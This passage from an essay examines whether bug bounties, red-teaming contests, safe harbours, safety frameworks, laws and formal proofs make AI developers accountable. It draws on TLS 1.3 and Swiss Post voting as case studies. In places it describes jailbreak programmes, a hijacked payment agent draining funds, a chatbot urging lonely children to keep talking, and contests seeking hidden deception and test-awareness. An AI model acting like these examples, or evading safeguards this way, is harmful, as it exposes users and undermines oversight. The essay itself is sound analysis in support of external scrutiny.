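| Atefi and colleagues | Firefox, stable releases | 9.3% | 10 × C_pub |
| Herr and colleagues | All products studied | 12.7% | 7 × C_pub |
| Herr and colleagues | Android, 2016–2017 | 21.9% | 4 × C_pub |
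| RAND, quoted by Flashpoint | Secret flaws | 5.7% a year | 17 × C_pub after one year |

These rates are too high to ignore, as Ozment argued, but they refute Rescorla's argument only if secret attacks do several times as much damage as public ones. The true probabilities are probably higher, because Ozment could count only people who reported a flaw while Microsoft was still preparing the patch. RAND's secret flaws lasted 6.9 years on average, and at 5.7% a year the chance of a second discovery over that time is about one in three. Secret attacks would then need to do only twice as much damage as public ones (C_priv = 2 × C_pub).

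C_pub has probably changed more. Rescorla wrote when most people installed patches by hand, and said automatic patching would make disclosure look better. Browsers now update automatically, so attackers have less time to exploit a flaw after it is announced.

Atefi and colleagues also found signs that fixing flaws makes the remaining ones harder to find. In Firefox, outsiders rediscovered a smaller share of the flaws in stable releases than in development versions, although more people reported flaws in the stable releases.

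AI may weaken Rescorla's argument further. In April 2026 Firefox's developers fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found, after an earlier model had led to 22 fixes. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes, contrary to Rescorla, that "the defects are finite" and that developers can now find them all. The jump from 22 to 271 doesn't prove this, since a better tool finds flaws that an older one missed. It would be stronger evidence if later searches with equally good tools found fewer flaws. But if attackers can get similar models, they can easily find the same flaws, so p rises and keeping flaws secret offers less protection.

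Rescorla's argument against searching for flaws is weakest when they can be repaired privately. He conceded in a footnote that the calculation changes if a vendor can fix a flaw without revealing it. Open-source projects generally can't do this because anyone can read the patch, but the operator of a hosted AI model can repair a safeguard on its own servers without announcing it. For such models, his reasoning supports private reporting and repair over ending the search, though the public would then never learn how often the safeguards had failed.

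### From Rethink Priorities' advice to current practice

Rethink Priorities studied AI bounties in the first half of 2023, when there were few to learn from, and recommended trying three kinds. Its first choice was a public bounty, in which an independent body or a government would define dangerous behaviour and pay up to $1 million to anyone who could produce it in a publicly available model. Its second choice was open contests run by laboratories, with a panel of judges and prizes of up to $10,000. Its third was private invitations to trusted testers, with prizes of up to $100,000.

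The invited testers would get much more access in return for vetting and confidentiality agreements. They might see the model's internal activity or train it further. Rethink Priorities also suggested a secure reading room, where reviewers could inspect a model's inner workings but not take a copy away. Rethink Priorities cited Hack the Pentagon, in which the US Department of Defense let vetted hackers attack its internal servers. It supported trials of public bounties but not yet a permanent programme, and advised organisers to reconsider every year whether models had become too dangerous for public testing.

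The laboratories have since mostly chosen vetted reviewers with private access for their most sensitive tests, as in OpenAI's and Anthropic's private jailbreak programmes. The top prizes in those programmes are well below what Rethink Priorities had in mind.

Companies also use private access to give defenders a head start. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* reported that Anthropic had restricted Mythos to a handful of organisations under Project Glasswing. Mozilla used the model to review its own browser, not to assess the model's safety. The UK AI Security Institute tested the model itself and confirmed that it could carry out multi-stage network attacks without human help. As a government body, the institute has no product to protect, though it may still depend on the company for early access.

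Some outside testers say private work leads to fixes. FAR.AI's staff profile, *Kellin Pelrine*, credits his teams' findings with strengthening safeguards in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The claim is plausible, but readers cannot check it because the profile does not identify the flaws or the changes.

### The objection to letting developers choose

Critics of vetted review can accept that some findings are dangerous and still object that the developer usually picks the reviewers, decides what they may see and controls what they publish. A reviewer who hopes for another invitation has a reason to be lenient. Rethink Priorities saw a conflict of interest when companies pay the people who test their products. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, told the Rethink Priorities researcher that avoiding such incentives was one of the biggest advantages of bounties.

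A hand-picked group may also miss problems that a more varied one would catch. Atefi and colleagues found that outside bug hunters reported significantly different types of flaws from the browser companies' own security teams. The types that attackers exploited differed from both, so neither group's reports alone were a good guide to what attackers would exploit next.

Private reporting can keep useful warnings from the public. In early 2023, users published alarming conversations with Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. Akash Wasil, whom Rethink Priorities consulted, argued that these conversations did very little harm and got policymakers interested in the risks of AI. Under a private bounty, the same users might have sent their examples to Microsoft instead of publishing them. OpenAI had not released the entries to its ChatGPT contest when Rethink Priorities wrote, even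 though many were presumably harmless.

Secrecy also makes delay easier. Microsoft took 758 days to patch one of the flaws in Ozment's study, and a second researcher independently found it before the patch came out, as an attacker could have done.

The most serious problem for accountability is that secrecy can hide a bad argument as easily as a dangerous fact. Suppose a company calls its model safe because 20 testers failed to break it in a week. The number of testers and the length of the test would barely help an attacker, but they let everyone else see how weak the evidence is. If the company withholds them along with the testers' prompts, readers cannot tell which omissions protect the public and which protect the company. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework doesn't settle this, because they deliberately left out every benefit of openness except security. Elsewhere in the paper, they acknowledge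 that holding laboratories accountable requires some transparency about the research inside them.

### Publishing the argument and restricting the evidence

A workable compromise is for the developer to publish its whole safety argument, including the exact claim, the steps that support it, the design of each test, the number of attempts and the result that would have counted as failure. The developer withholds only details that would help attackers more than defenders, such as working jailbreaks and hazardous biology, and marks each omission. Trusted reviewers read the full version, in a secure room if necessary, and publish their own judgement of whether the hidden evidence supports the argument.

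Each group then does the work it is best placed to do. In the example of the 20 testers, anyone could propose defeaters without access to the model, for instance by objecting that a week was too short or asking whether the testers had tried languages other than English. Only a vetted reviewer could read the transcripts and discover that three testers had nearly succeeded.

Rethink Priorities proposed a rule that would make this harder to abuse. Organisers would publish bounty submissions by default, and judges would publicly explain why they were withholding any they considered too dangerous. It pointed to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which included examples of dangerous prompts and answers with some details removed.

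The public still has to trust the reviewers, and the arrangement works poorly if the developer has the final say on what to remove. Reviewers would be in a stronger position if someone other than the developer appointed them and settled disputes over redactions. They should at least be free to say how much was removed and whether they agree with the reasons given.

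## The case that an invitation alone is not accountability

Critics of voluntary schemes accept that outsiders find real flaws. Their first objection is that finding a flaw gives an outsider no power over the developer. Even if someone else appointed the reviewers, the developer would still decide what to do about their findings.

### The decisions a developer keeps

A developer that invites criticism still chooses what to publish, which failures count, who may test, when testing ends and whether to act on the results. Each choice can be reasonable by itself, since no company can publish everything and every contest needs rules and a closing date. The problem is that a single company with a product to sell makes all five choices.

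Suppose a company is about to release a tutoring chatbot for children and invites the public to attack it for two weeks. It publishes a list of forbidden outputs, but not the results of its own tests. A child psychologist finds that the chatbot urges lonely pupils to keep talking late into the night. Nothing on the list covers this, so the judges reject her entry. Other people submit 300 successful attacks, and the company pays the prizes and releases the chatbot on the planned date. It can truthfully say that hundreds of outsiders tested the product, but outsiders don't know how many of the 300 attacks still work, and no one can force the company to tell them.

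The company's only risk is bad publicity. That matters more than some critics think, because parents who hear about the psychologist's finding may stop using the chatbot if they have a better alternative.

Weedon, a former head of red-teaming at the games company Niantic, raised similar concerns about OpenAI's August 2025 contest. She welcomed it, but asked who decided what counted as evidence and which risks deserved attention. OpenAI wanted previously unreported vulnerabilities, such as hidden deception or a model's awareness that it is being tested. Weedon could not tell which vulnerabilities OpenAI already knew about or whether it had fixed them. A company that rewards only new findings can keep collecting them without fixing old problems.

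Weedon wanted OpenAI to disclose which risks it chose to reduce and why, how it weighed different points of view, and whether the findings changed anything. Without that information, readers could not tell a working safety process from "accountability theater", whatever the contestants found. Weedon also thought it was an open question which company was responsible for acting on a reported risk, because other companies could build products on the models.

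### Whether red-teaming is security theatre

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) asked in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* whether AI red-teaming is security theatre, a measure that makes people feel safer without doing much to protect them. They examined six publicised exercises, on Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude and the assorted models at DEF CON. Every exercise uncovered problematic or risky behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold a model.

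That result is striking, but it has two limitations. If the developers repaired the worst problems, they may have been right to go ahead. A sample of publicised exercises would also miss any company that cancelled a model after testing and never publicised the test.

The critics' better evidence is that outsiders could learn little afterwards. Organisers published examples of the harmful behaviour in three of the six cases, and a full set of attacks (38,961) in only one. Developers followed no common standard for reporting repairs, and Feffer and colleagues often could not tell whether the developers had dealt with the risks. No organisers disclosed the full cost of their test, which independent groups could have used to estimate what a comparable one requires.

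Large numbers of testers can also make testing look more thorough than it was. Crowd workers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and visitors to live events completed only one task. Some testers kept attacking the same kind of weakness because it gave quick results, so harder areas may have gone untested. Teams of experts had more time and sometimes tested models without safeguards. In two cases, red-teaming went on for six or seven months before release.

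Feffer and colleagues also warned that a company's own testers may never recommend blocking a release because of conflicts of interest, while outsiders may recommend it but usually cannot make it happen. They suggested that a team of both could help if someone disclosed what it recommended and what the company then did. The disclosure is probably more important than the mix, because a company may have good reasons to overrule its testers but would then have to state them.

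Feffer and colleagues were less critical of red-teaming than the phrase "security theater" suggests. In all six cases, it exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The researchers objected to presenting it as an answer to every risk, especially when regulators were asking for something more definite. The exercises date from 2023 or earlier, and testing methods have changed a great deal since, but the imbalance of power the researchers described does not depend on the methods.

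### What the public gets to decide

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues for the research institute Data & Society, draws on 26 interviews and observations of three public red-teaming events. It finds that most exercises follow four steps. The organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system and invite them to provoke bad behaviour. Someone then uses the evidence to reduce that behaviour and to test later models.

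The developer has already built the system by the time the public tests it. Participants can show where it fails, but they have no direct influence on systems still in development. Singh and colleagues call this a power asymmetry. They still think public red-teaming events are useful for public education, because people learn what the models can do and how they go wrong.

Red-teaming in the military and in computer security often examines an organisation as well as its technology. Researchers who studied the Challenger shuttle disaster likewise looked for its causes in routine practices. Typing prompts into a chatbot will not reveal organisational failures, such as a known fault that nobody was assigned to check.

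People who study these events distinguish between instrumental public feedback, which improves the system, and deliberative feedback, which helps people decide what they want from the system and from those who run it. If testers find that a model gives Spanish speakers the wrong date for an election, the developer can use the finding instrumentally by adding similar questions to its tests and reducing the error rate. A deliberative response would be to ask how many such errors are tolerable, whether the model should answer questions about voting at all, and who should decide.

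Both purposes are legitimate, but developers have mostly sought the first kind of feedback. The underlying disagreement goes back about a century, to the American journalist Walter Lippmann and the philosopher John Dewey. Lippmann thought modern government was too complex for ordinary citizens to direct, and wanted experts to manage it. Dewey replied that experts who do not hear from the public end up running an oligarchy for the benefit of a few. An open contest lets the public take part, as Dewey wanted, but usually leaves the decisions to experts.

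Outsiders have more control when they organise the test themselves. In January 2024, the AI Democracy Project had experts test five leading models' answers to election misinformation. People who test without an invitation can choose their own questions, but they go without whatever protection an invitation would have given them.

### The risks of testing without permission

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that most leading developers' terms of service prohibited jailbreaks and other ways around safeguards, even for research. A company could close the account of an uninvited tester in the United States who broke the terms, often without explanation or appeal.

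The developer might also sue. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil lawsuits over unauthorised access to a computer, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them over circumventing technical protection of copyrighted work. How these laws apply to attacks on AI models is complicated, and few academics can afford to find out in court.

The researchers knew of account suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who had investigated what he called its "visual plagiarism problem". It gave no warning or reason, and he lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions. It also warned users in its terms of service that if they knowingly infringed copyright and cost the company money, "we're going to come find You".

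Much of this evidence comes from informal conversations among the researchers and their colleagues. The researchers withheld most details to protect people's anonymity, and they acknowledged that their sample left out anyone who was deterred from starting by the legal risk. Among those who started, they saw an incentive to study milder attacks and to share sensitive findings only with close contacts. If many people respond this way, the published research will understate the most serious flaws.

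They proposed that companies make two promises. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits if they followed a published disclosure policy, even when they provoked outputs that the terms of service forbid. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts from suspension, or at least ensure that accounts suspended by mistake were restored. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and leave other people's data alone.

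Such promises offer little protection if the company alone judges whether a researcher acted in good faith, as Meta's and Anthropic's policies allowed at the time. Under the proposal, a researcher could defend her conduct in court. The proposal would not protect someone who claimed to be doing research while planning a crime.

Accounts are harder to protect, because a company cannot easily distinguish a researcher from an attacker during a test. The proposal offers two solutions. Universities or non-profits could vouch for researchers in advance, using access keys that the company could trace, and take responsibility for any misuse. Or the company could run a transparent appeals process, ideally with independent reviewers. Neither would remove the risk of prosecution, because a company cannot waive the criminal law. Someone testing whether an image generator will produce illegal pictures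 would still need the government to provide legal protection.

### What developers have adopted since

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the 2024 proposal, but its scope remained unclear. More than 350 researchers and advocates then signed an open letter in support, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The rest of the industry responded weakly, and almost a year later Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

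In March 2025, Longpre and Appel presented a broader plan by 34 authors for coordinated flaw reporting. Besides the coordination centre, it included legal wording that companies could copy, promising not to sue a researcher unless they had evidence that she had broken their rules. The researcher would not have to prove her innocence first. Under the plan, people could also report flaws anonymously and still follow the repair, which ordinary email does not allow. Companies would accept reports about safety and trustworthiness as well as security.

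OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all helped develop FLARE-AI, a shared reporting form that Longpre and colleagues published in 2026 after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. But each company still decides what to do with the reports it receives.

Legal protection has advanced less. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to sue good-faith researchers. They also promise to exempt them from some terms of service and to support them if someone else sues. The announcement named Anthropic as a customer but named no AI laboratory that had adopted the safe harbour.

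The US Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. HackerOne's chief legal officer said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that the policy does not necessarily cover all AI research. CyberScoop also found that OpenAI and Anthropic controlled outside testing more tightly. OpenAI selects members of its red-teaming network from applicants and may use some for only five to ten hours a year. Anthropic tells researchers to do only what they need to prove that a vulnerability exists.

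Developers can do better without waiting for a new law. As *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out, they could publish explicit permission to test, accept reports of many kinds of harm and promise not to retaliate. These steps would cost little compared with training a model, so it is hard to see why a company that says it welcomes outside scrutiny would refuse them.

### What safety frameworks promise outsiders

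Many large developers publish a safety framework, a policy on how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the organisation SaferAI, rated 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

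The companies promised outsiders very little in their frameworks. Anthropic scored highest, at 50%, for letting third parties repeat its tests of what a model can do, and OpenAI came second with 25%. Both treated such involvement as discretionary. They had the same scores for letting third parties repeat stress tests of the safeguards, and the other ten companies scored 10% or less on that measure. All 12 scored zero for a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. A company could therefore invite an evaluator and block publication of findings it disliked without breaking its framework.

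Commitments to outside audits were stronger. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for promising an annual external audit of whether it follows its framework. SaferAI helped write that framework, so the score should be treated with some caution, although Stelling and colleagues disclosed this involvement and published their reasoning. Anthropic scored 75% for roughly annual reviews, but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that staff had written a safety report without checking whether its conclusions were right.

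Companies can also weaken their promises. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. By August its framework said only that it "may" give such teams unredacted versions of its publications. Under OpenAI's framework, the company's leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk.

The ratings cover what companies wrote, so a company might do better or worse in practice. xAI, for example, promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, a document that describes a model and its test results. The scores also predate the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy. But a promise that leaves everything to the company's discretion is a weak basis for accountability even if the company behaves well, because outsiders have no commitment to hold it to.

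### What the law adds

A law can require a company to answer and punish it if it doesn't. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does some of this. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. For each new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far third-party evaluators were involved (DLA Piper, 2025). A model card can satisfy this reporting duty, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

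SB 53 does not require a developer to let any outside evaluators in. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says a developer must disclose evaluators' involvement "(if any)", so a company that used none can apparently comply by saying so. An earlier draft would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly analysis. The final law dropped this requirement. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the state might therefore enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

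Under SB 53, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. For a company just over the law's revenue threshold, the maximum fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The rule may also discourage clear promises, because a commitment to outside testing before every release is much easier to break than a statement that the company "may consider" it. Most of the frameworks used such language before SB 53 took effect, and the law gives companies little reason to remove it.

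New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the governor signed the final version in March 2026, and large developers will have to publish and follow a framework. As in California, they must report how far third-party evaluators were involved, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, but they need not involve any. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

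The main difference from California may turn out to be the regulator. New York's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). An agency that can write rules and follow up on developers' answers is closer to Bovens's idea of a forum than a prosecutor who acts only after a violation.

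Both state laws face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reported.

The European Union asks for more outside evaluation but less publication. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories send their frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office. They must publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk, roughly a large-scale danger from the most capable models.

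Signatories to the Code must also have qualified independent evaluators test these models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company has searched and found no suitable evaluator. The Code is voluntary, but the Act is binding, and the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Europe comes closest to meeting the critics' demands because an official body can question the company and impose a substantial penalty. The public sees less of the evidence than the AI Office does and has to trust the office to ask good questions. Californians can read more themselves, but they have no right to a reply.

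### The developers' reply

Developers can answer that they opened up before any of these laws existed. Twelve companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and lawmakers in California and Brussels later created legal duties concerning such documents. Developers also published model cards voluntarily for years before California accepted them as legal disclosures. Bounties and contests also produce evidence about how safeguards fail, which regulators would struggle to gather on their own.

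There is also a case for prolonging this stage. Nobody yet knows the best way to test a frontier model, and a law that required today's methods would soon be out of date. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible frameworks may suit companies that are still learning how to manage these risks. A company fined for every flaw it disclosed might search less thoroughly for flaws or stop disclosing them.

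The history is right, and it is a good reason to keep inviting outsiders, but it does not answer the critics' main point, which is that someone else should also have power over the company. Some of the most useful facts also came from people no company had invited. Longpre and colleagues credit independent researchers with finding unexpected flaws that informed debates about regulation, at a time when researchers could lose their accounts for doing this work.

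Open review and regulation can support each other. California's SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. If a company reports that its safeguards worked and an outside tester has evidence that they failed, the state's attorney general may have a case. A tester who has signed a non-disclosure agreement may be unable to publish that evidence, so the terms of a private bounty can affect whether the law is enforced.

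## The case for inviting formal proofs

A tester who breaks a safeguard can show a regulator that it fails, but an unsuccessful attack is much weaker evidence that the safeguard works, because the next attack might succeed. Advocates of formal verification therefore want developers to invite proofs that a particular kind of failure cannot happen, in a form that outsiders can check on their own computers.

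### What a proof adds to a failed attack

Suppose 1,000 attacks on a payment agent all fail. If they were a random sample of the requests the agent will receive, we could say with 95% confidence that the agent fails on fewer than about 0.3% of requests, since (1 − 0.003)^1000 is about 5%. An agent that handles a million requests a year could still fail up to about 3,000 times. Attackers also search for a request that works rather than choosing at random, and 1,000 failed attempts are weak evidence that no such request exists.

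A proof covers every request at once, within its assumptions. *Is AI the Catalyst for Practical Software Verification?* (2025) describes finding one as a search for a text that a proof checker will accept as showing that a program meets its specification. No method can decide this for every program, so the search needs guidance and may take years. Checking the result is much easier. The checker goes through the steps one by one and rejects any that breaks the rules of logic. In many checkers, a small core of code determines whether a proof is accepted, and experts can study that core closely.

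Formal proofs are unusually well suited to open review because a proof checker applies the same rules whether a proof comes from a famous laboratory or an unknown student. With a safety case, readers have to judge for themselves whether the steps are persuasive.

A reader still has to examine whether the proof is valid, whether the specification captures what people want, and whether the mathematical model matches the real system. A computer helps mainly with checking the proof's validity.

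### A payment agent that keeps to its limit

A household gives an AI agent access to its bank account. The developer promises that the agent will never send a payment above £1,000, and publishes this specification, where p_i is the size of the i-th payment:

p_i ≤ £1,000 for every i

A language model decides whom to pay and how much, and nobody can predict everything it will do, so the developer puts a short program between the model and the bank. The program forwards requests for £1,000 or less and refuses larger ones. Every request falls into one of these two cases, which proves that no payment can exceed £1,000, even if a criminal has hijacked the model.

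The agent sends ten payments of £900 to a stranger one morning. The household loses £9,000, but the proof is still correct because the specification didn't limit the total.

Anyone who read the specification could have pointed this out and proposed a better one, under which the payments in any 24 hours add up to no more than £1,000. The program now keeps a running total, T, of the payments it has forwarded in the past 24 hours, and forwards a new payment p only if T + p ≤ £1,000. A second payment of £900 would bring the total to £1,800, so the program refuses it. The new proof works by induction. T starts at zero, no forwarded payment can take it above £1,000, and old payments dropping out can only reduce it.

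The household could still lose more than £1,000 if the mathematical model is wrong. Suppose the model assumes that a single program handles requests one at a time, but the company runs two copies for speed. Each copy reads T = 0 and forwards £900.

A proof's validity also needs attention, because most checkers let an author assume a statement without proving it. An author who assumes that nobody will ever request more than £1,000 can "prove" the original limit for a program that has no limit. A careful reader has the checker list every assumption.

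Neither specification prevents a single payment of £900 to a fraudster. A program can compare two numbers, but there is no simple formula for recognising a fraudster.

### How academics tested TLS 1.3 before its release

The web encryption protocol TLS is the best example of outsiders using formal proofs to improve a design. When a browser connects to a bank, the two exchange messages, called a handshake, to agree on secret keys and let the bank prove its identity. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, designs TLS in public, and anyone can join in.

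The TLS working group used to release each version of the protocol first and repair it later. In *An Analysis of the Transport Layer Security Protocol* (2018), van der Merwe gives an example of how this could go wrong. A defence added in a 2006 version left a tiny timing difference that the designers thought nobody could exploit. Researchers exploited it in 2013, and the full repair took about 500 lines of new code in OpenSSL alone. Academics also had little reason to help before a release, since they won most recognition for breaking protocols already in use.

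The group began drafting TLS 1.3 in 2014 and asked academics to analyse the drafts before release. Cremers, Horvat and colleagues (2016), in *Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3*, examined the tenth draft with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol or proofs that none exist. They wrote rules for what honest browsers and servers do and what an attacker who controls the network can do. With much manual guidance, Tamarin proved that the draft met its main goals for any number of simultaneous connections.

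The researchers then added a feature the working group was planning, which would let a server ask a user to prove her identity later in a connection. This time they found an attack. Alice connects to Charlie, who is dishonest, and Charlie connects to Bob's server. Charlie arranges the two connections so that the data Alice will sign looks the same for both. When Bob asks Charlie to prove his identity, Charlie passes the request to Alice and sends her signature back to Bob, who believes Charlie is Alice.

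The working group changed the next draft so that the signature also covered a message that would differ between the two connections. Someone had already suggested this change, but the group hadn't known that security depended on it. Another team analysed the tenth draft and judged it secure, but missed the attack, presumably because the planned feature was not yet officially part of the design, as van der Merwe notes. Both teams' results about the tenth draft could be right, because proving one version secure doesn't prove that the next one is.

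In 2017 Cremers, Horvat and colleagues returned to the protocol at draft 21 in *A Comprehensive Symbolic Analysis of TLS 1.3*. The modelling took about three months, mostly spent breaking the main proofs into smaller pieces that the Tamarin prover could handle. One automatically generated proof ran to almost a million lines. Someone else could check all the proofs in about a day on a computer with enough memory.

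Cremers and colleagues modelled six of the eight security properties listed in the specification. They left out protection of the parties' identities and protection against attackers who force a connection to use older, weaker encryption. They also assumed that the underlying ciphers were perfect. They published a copy of the specification annotated to show which parts they had modelled, which they had simplified and often why, so a reader could check the coverage without learning to use Tamarin. AI developers who publish proofs could do the same with little extra work.

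The second analysis also turned up a problem that violated none of the required properties. A server can ask a user for a certificate, reject it and carry on without telling her. Suppose the server keeps data from identified users in a secure database and everything else in an insecure log. The user believes the server has accepted her certificate and sends confidential data, which ends up in the log. The working group decided not to change TLS 1.3 and left applications to deal with the problem.

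That decision may have been reasonable, but no outsider could overturn it. The proofs made the researchers' objection precise, and because the group's process was public, everyone could see that it had heard the objection and declined to act. Outsiders who report a flaw to an AI company seldom learn that much.

### What the TLS proofs missed

The IETF published TLS 1.3 in August 2018. The following spring, Drucker and Gueron's *Selfie* described an attack on connections in which two machines identify each other with a secret key they already share. If a machine uses the same key both to make and to receive connections, an attacker can send the machine's own messages back to it. The machine then treats the connection as one with its partner, when it is actually connected to itself.

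Kobeissi (2019), in *selfie attack*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, was not surprised that the earlier proofs had missed the Selfie attack, because researchers had concentrated on other kinds of attack that could do much more damage. That is a fair defence of the researchers, but it also means that someone who had heard only that experts had "formally verified" TLS 1.3 would have trusted it too much. The IETF later published a standard for using such keys that includes an appendix on preventing Selfie.

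Proofs also go out of date. Paterson and van der Merwe (2016), in *Reactive and Proactive Standardisation of TLS*, noted that the drafts changed so quickly that researchers' analyses soon stopped applying. At a workshop in February 2016, two years into the work, the group still lacked a full list of requirements. Paterson and van der Merwe suggested that the group might have done better to settle the requirements first, then design the protocol, prove it secure and release it. They also thought a competition like NIST's might suit TLS.

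The same problem has come back with ML-KEM, a method from NIST's competition for agreeing on keys that should resist quantum computers. Sardar (2026) points out in *Potential Risks of Standalone ML-KEM in TLS 1.3* that using ML-KEM alone breaks existing proofs made with ProVerif, another verification program. In the older method, the two sides do matching calculations and can swap roles, and the proofs rely on this symmetry, which ML-KEM lacks. This does not make the new design insecure, but somebody has to prove its security again.

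People are still checking the standard independently. In September 2026 Symbolic Software (2026) used its own verification program, Verifpal, to check nineteen questions about TLS 1.3. Verifpal found no attack for sixteen of them and found the counterexamples the company had expected for the other three. The analysis was too large for a machine with 64 GB of memory, so the company rented a computer. The analysis allowed each participant only two simultaneous connections, so it would miss an attack that needs three. The proofs by Cremers and colleagues covered any number of connections.

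The IETF has since made formal analysis a regular part of its work on TLS. A panel of experts advises on whether a proposed change needs a new proof, and the working group can accept, reject or modify the advice. According to the IETF's *TLS FATT*, the panel's membership is public but its deliberations are private. Even this very open process therefore relies partly on selected reviewers working in private. Specialists are also in short supply. In *Extensions to TLS FATT Process*, Sardar (2026) reports that the problems facing those who do the analysis include difficulty contacting the panel and getting timely answers.

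### Swiss Post's public test and the false election proofs

Swiss Post, the national postal service, had a more embarrassing experience with an internet voting system it had bought from the Spanish company Scytl. For every election, the system was meant to generate new cryptographic proofs that it had counted the votes correctly. These differ from a single proof about the software, but as with formal verification, the public was supposed to rely on a computer check instead of trusting the operator.

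The system encrypts each vote. After voting ends, several servers take turns shuffling the encrypted votes so that nobody can connect a vote with a voter. Each server must prove that it output the same votes it received. The servers also decrypt the votes and must prove that they did so correctly. If the proofs are sound, a server that changes a vote will fail the check.

Swiss Post invited the public to attack the system from 25 February to 24 March 2019. It offered up to 50,000 Swiss francs for a way to change votes without detection, and it made the source code available to researchers who accepted its terms. Those terms restricted publication until 45 days after a researcher's last exchange with the owners about a flaw. About 3,200 people registered. They submitted 173 findings, and Swiss Post accepted 16, all in its lowest severity category. Nobody in the official test managed to manipulate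 a vote.

On 12 March, while the test was still running, three cryptographers working outside it showed that a dishonest operator could change votes during the shuffle and still produce a proof that passed (Lewis, Pereira and Teague, 2019, *Ceci n'est pas une preuve*). The proof depends on commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. A server commits to certain numbers and should be unable to change them later. In Scytl's version, anyone who knew a particular secret could change the numbers afterwards, and nothing ensured that the server operators didn't know it.

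Lewis and colleagues published a small demonstration in which four votes, for options 2, 2, 3 and 7, went into the shuffle and votes for 2, 3, 3 and 7 came out. One vote had moved from option 2 to option 3, and the system's checker accepted the result. Thomas Haines and Rolf Haenni had each found the same flaw independently, which suggests that it wasn't especially hard for specialists to find.

Swiss Post replied that an attacker would have needed control of its secure computers and help from insiders. That is true, but the proofs were meant to protect voters from those insiders. Swiss Post also acknowledged that the error had been found in 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it, so the public test exposed an incomplete repair as well as the error itself.

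Lewis, Pereira and Teague soon found a second flaw, in the proof of decryption. They explained in *How not to prove your election outcome* that a dishonest decryption service could turn valid votes into nonsense, which officials would not count, and still pass the check. The full analysis by Haines, Lewis and colleagues (2020), also titled *How Not To Prove Your Election Outcome*, found failures in both the checks available to individual voters and the checks on the overall count. Some cantons were already using a version of the system with individual checks, which Swiss Post suspended at the end of March, before the national vote in May.

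Most contestants in the official test attacked the running service from outside, and it held up well. The cryptographers found critical flaws in the code that generated the proofs. Finding them required knowing the theory and recognizing that the code didn't satisfy its assumptions. The underlying mathematics was sound, but Scytl's code implemented something slightly different. Without the cryptographers' paper, readers would have taken the official result of 3,200 participants and no successful manipulation as strong evidence that the system was secure.

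Unlike most AI companies, Swiss Post had a customer that could refuse the product. Cantons need federal permission to use electronic voting, so the flaws had consequences beyond bad publicity. In June 2019 the federal government dropped its plan to make internet voting a regular option nationwide.

Swiss Post developed a new system, began publishing its design and code in 2021 and set up a permanent bug bounty with rewards of up to €250,000. The programme has produced serious findings. Véronique Cortier, Alexandre Debant and Pierrick Gaudry showed that dishonest authorities could secretly learn how chosen voters had voted, even when the required number of other authorities behaved honestly. They found the flaw before any canton had used the new system in an election. In another public test in 2022, about 3,400 people failed to break in. Three cantons resumed trials in June 2023, four years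 after the suspension.

### Bugs in verified software

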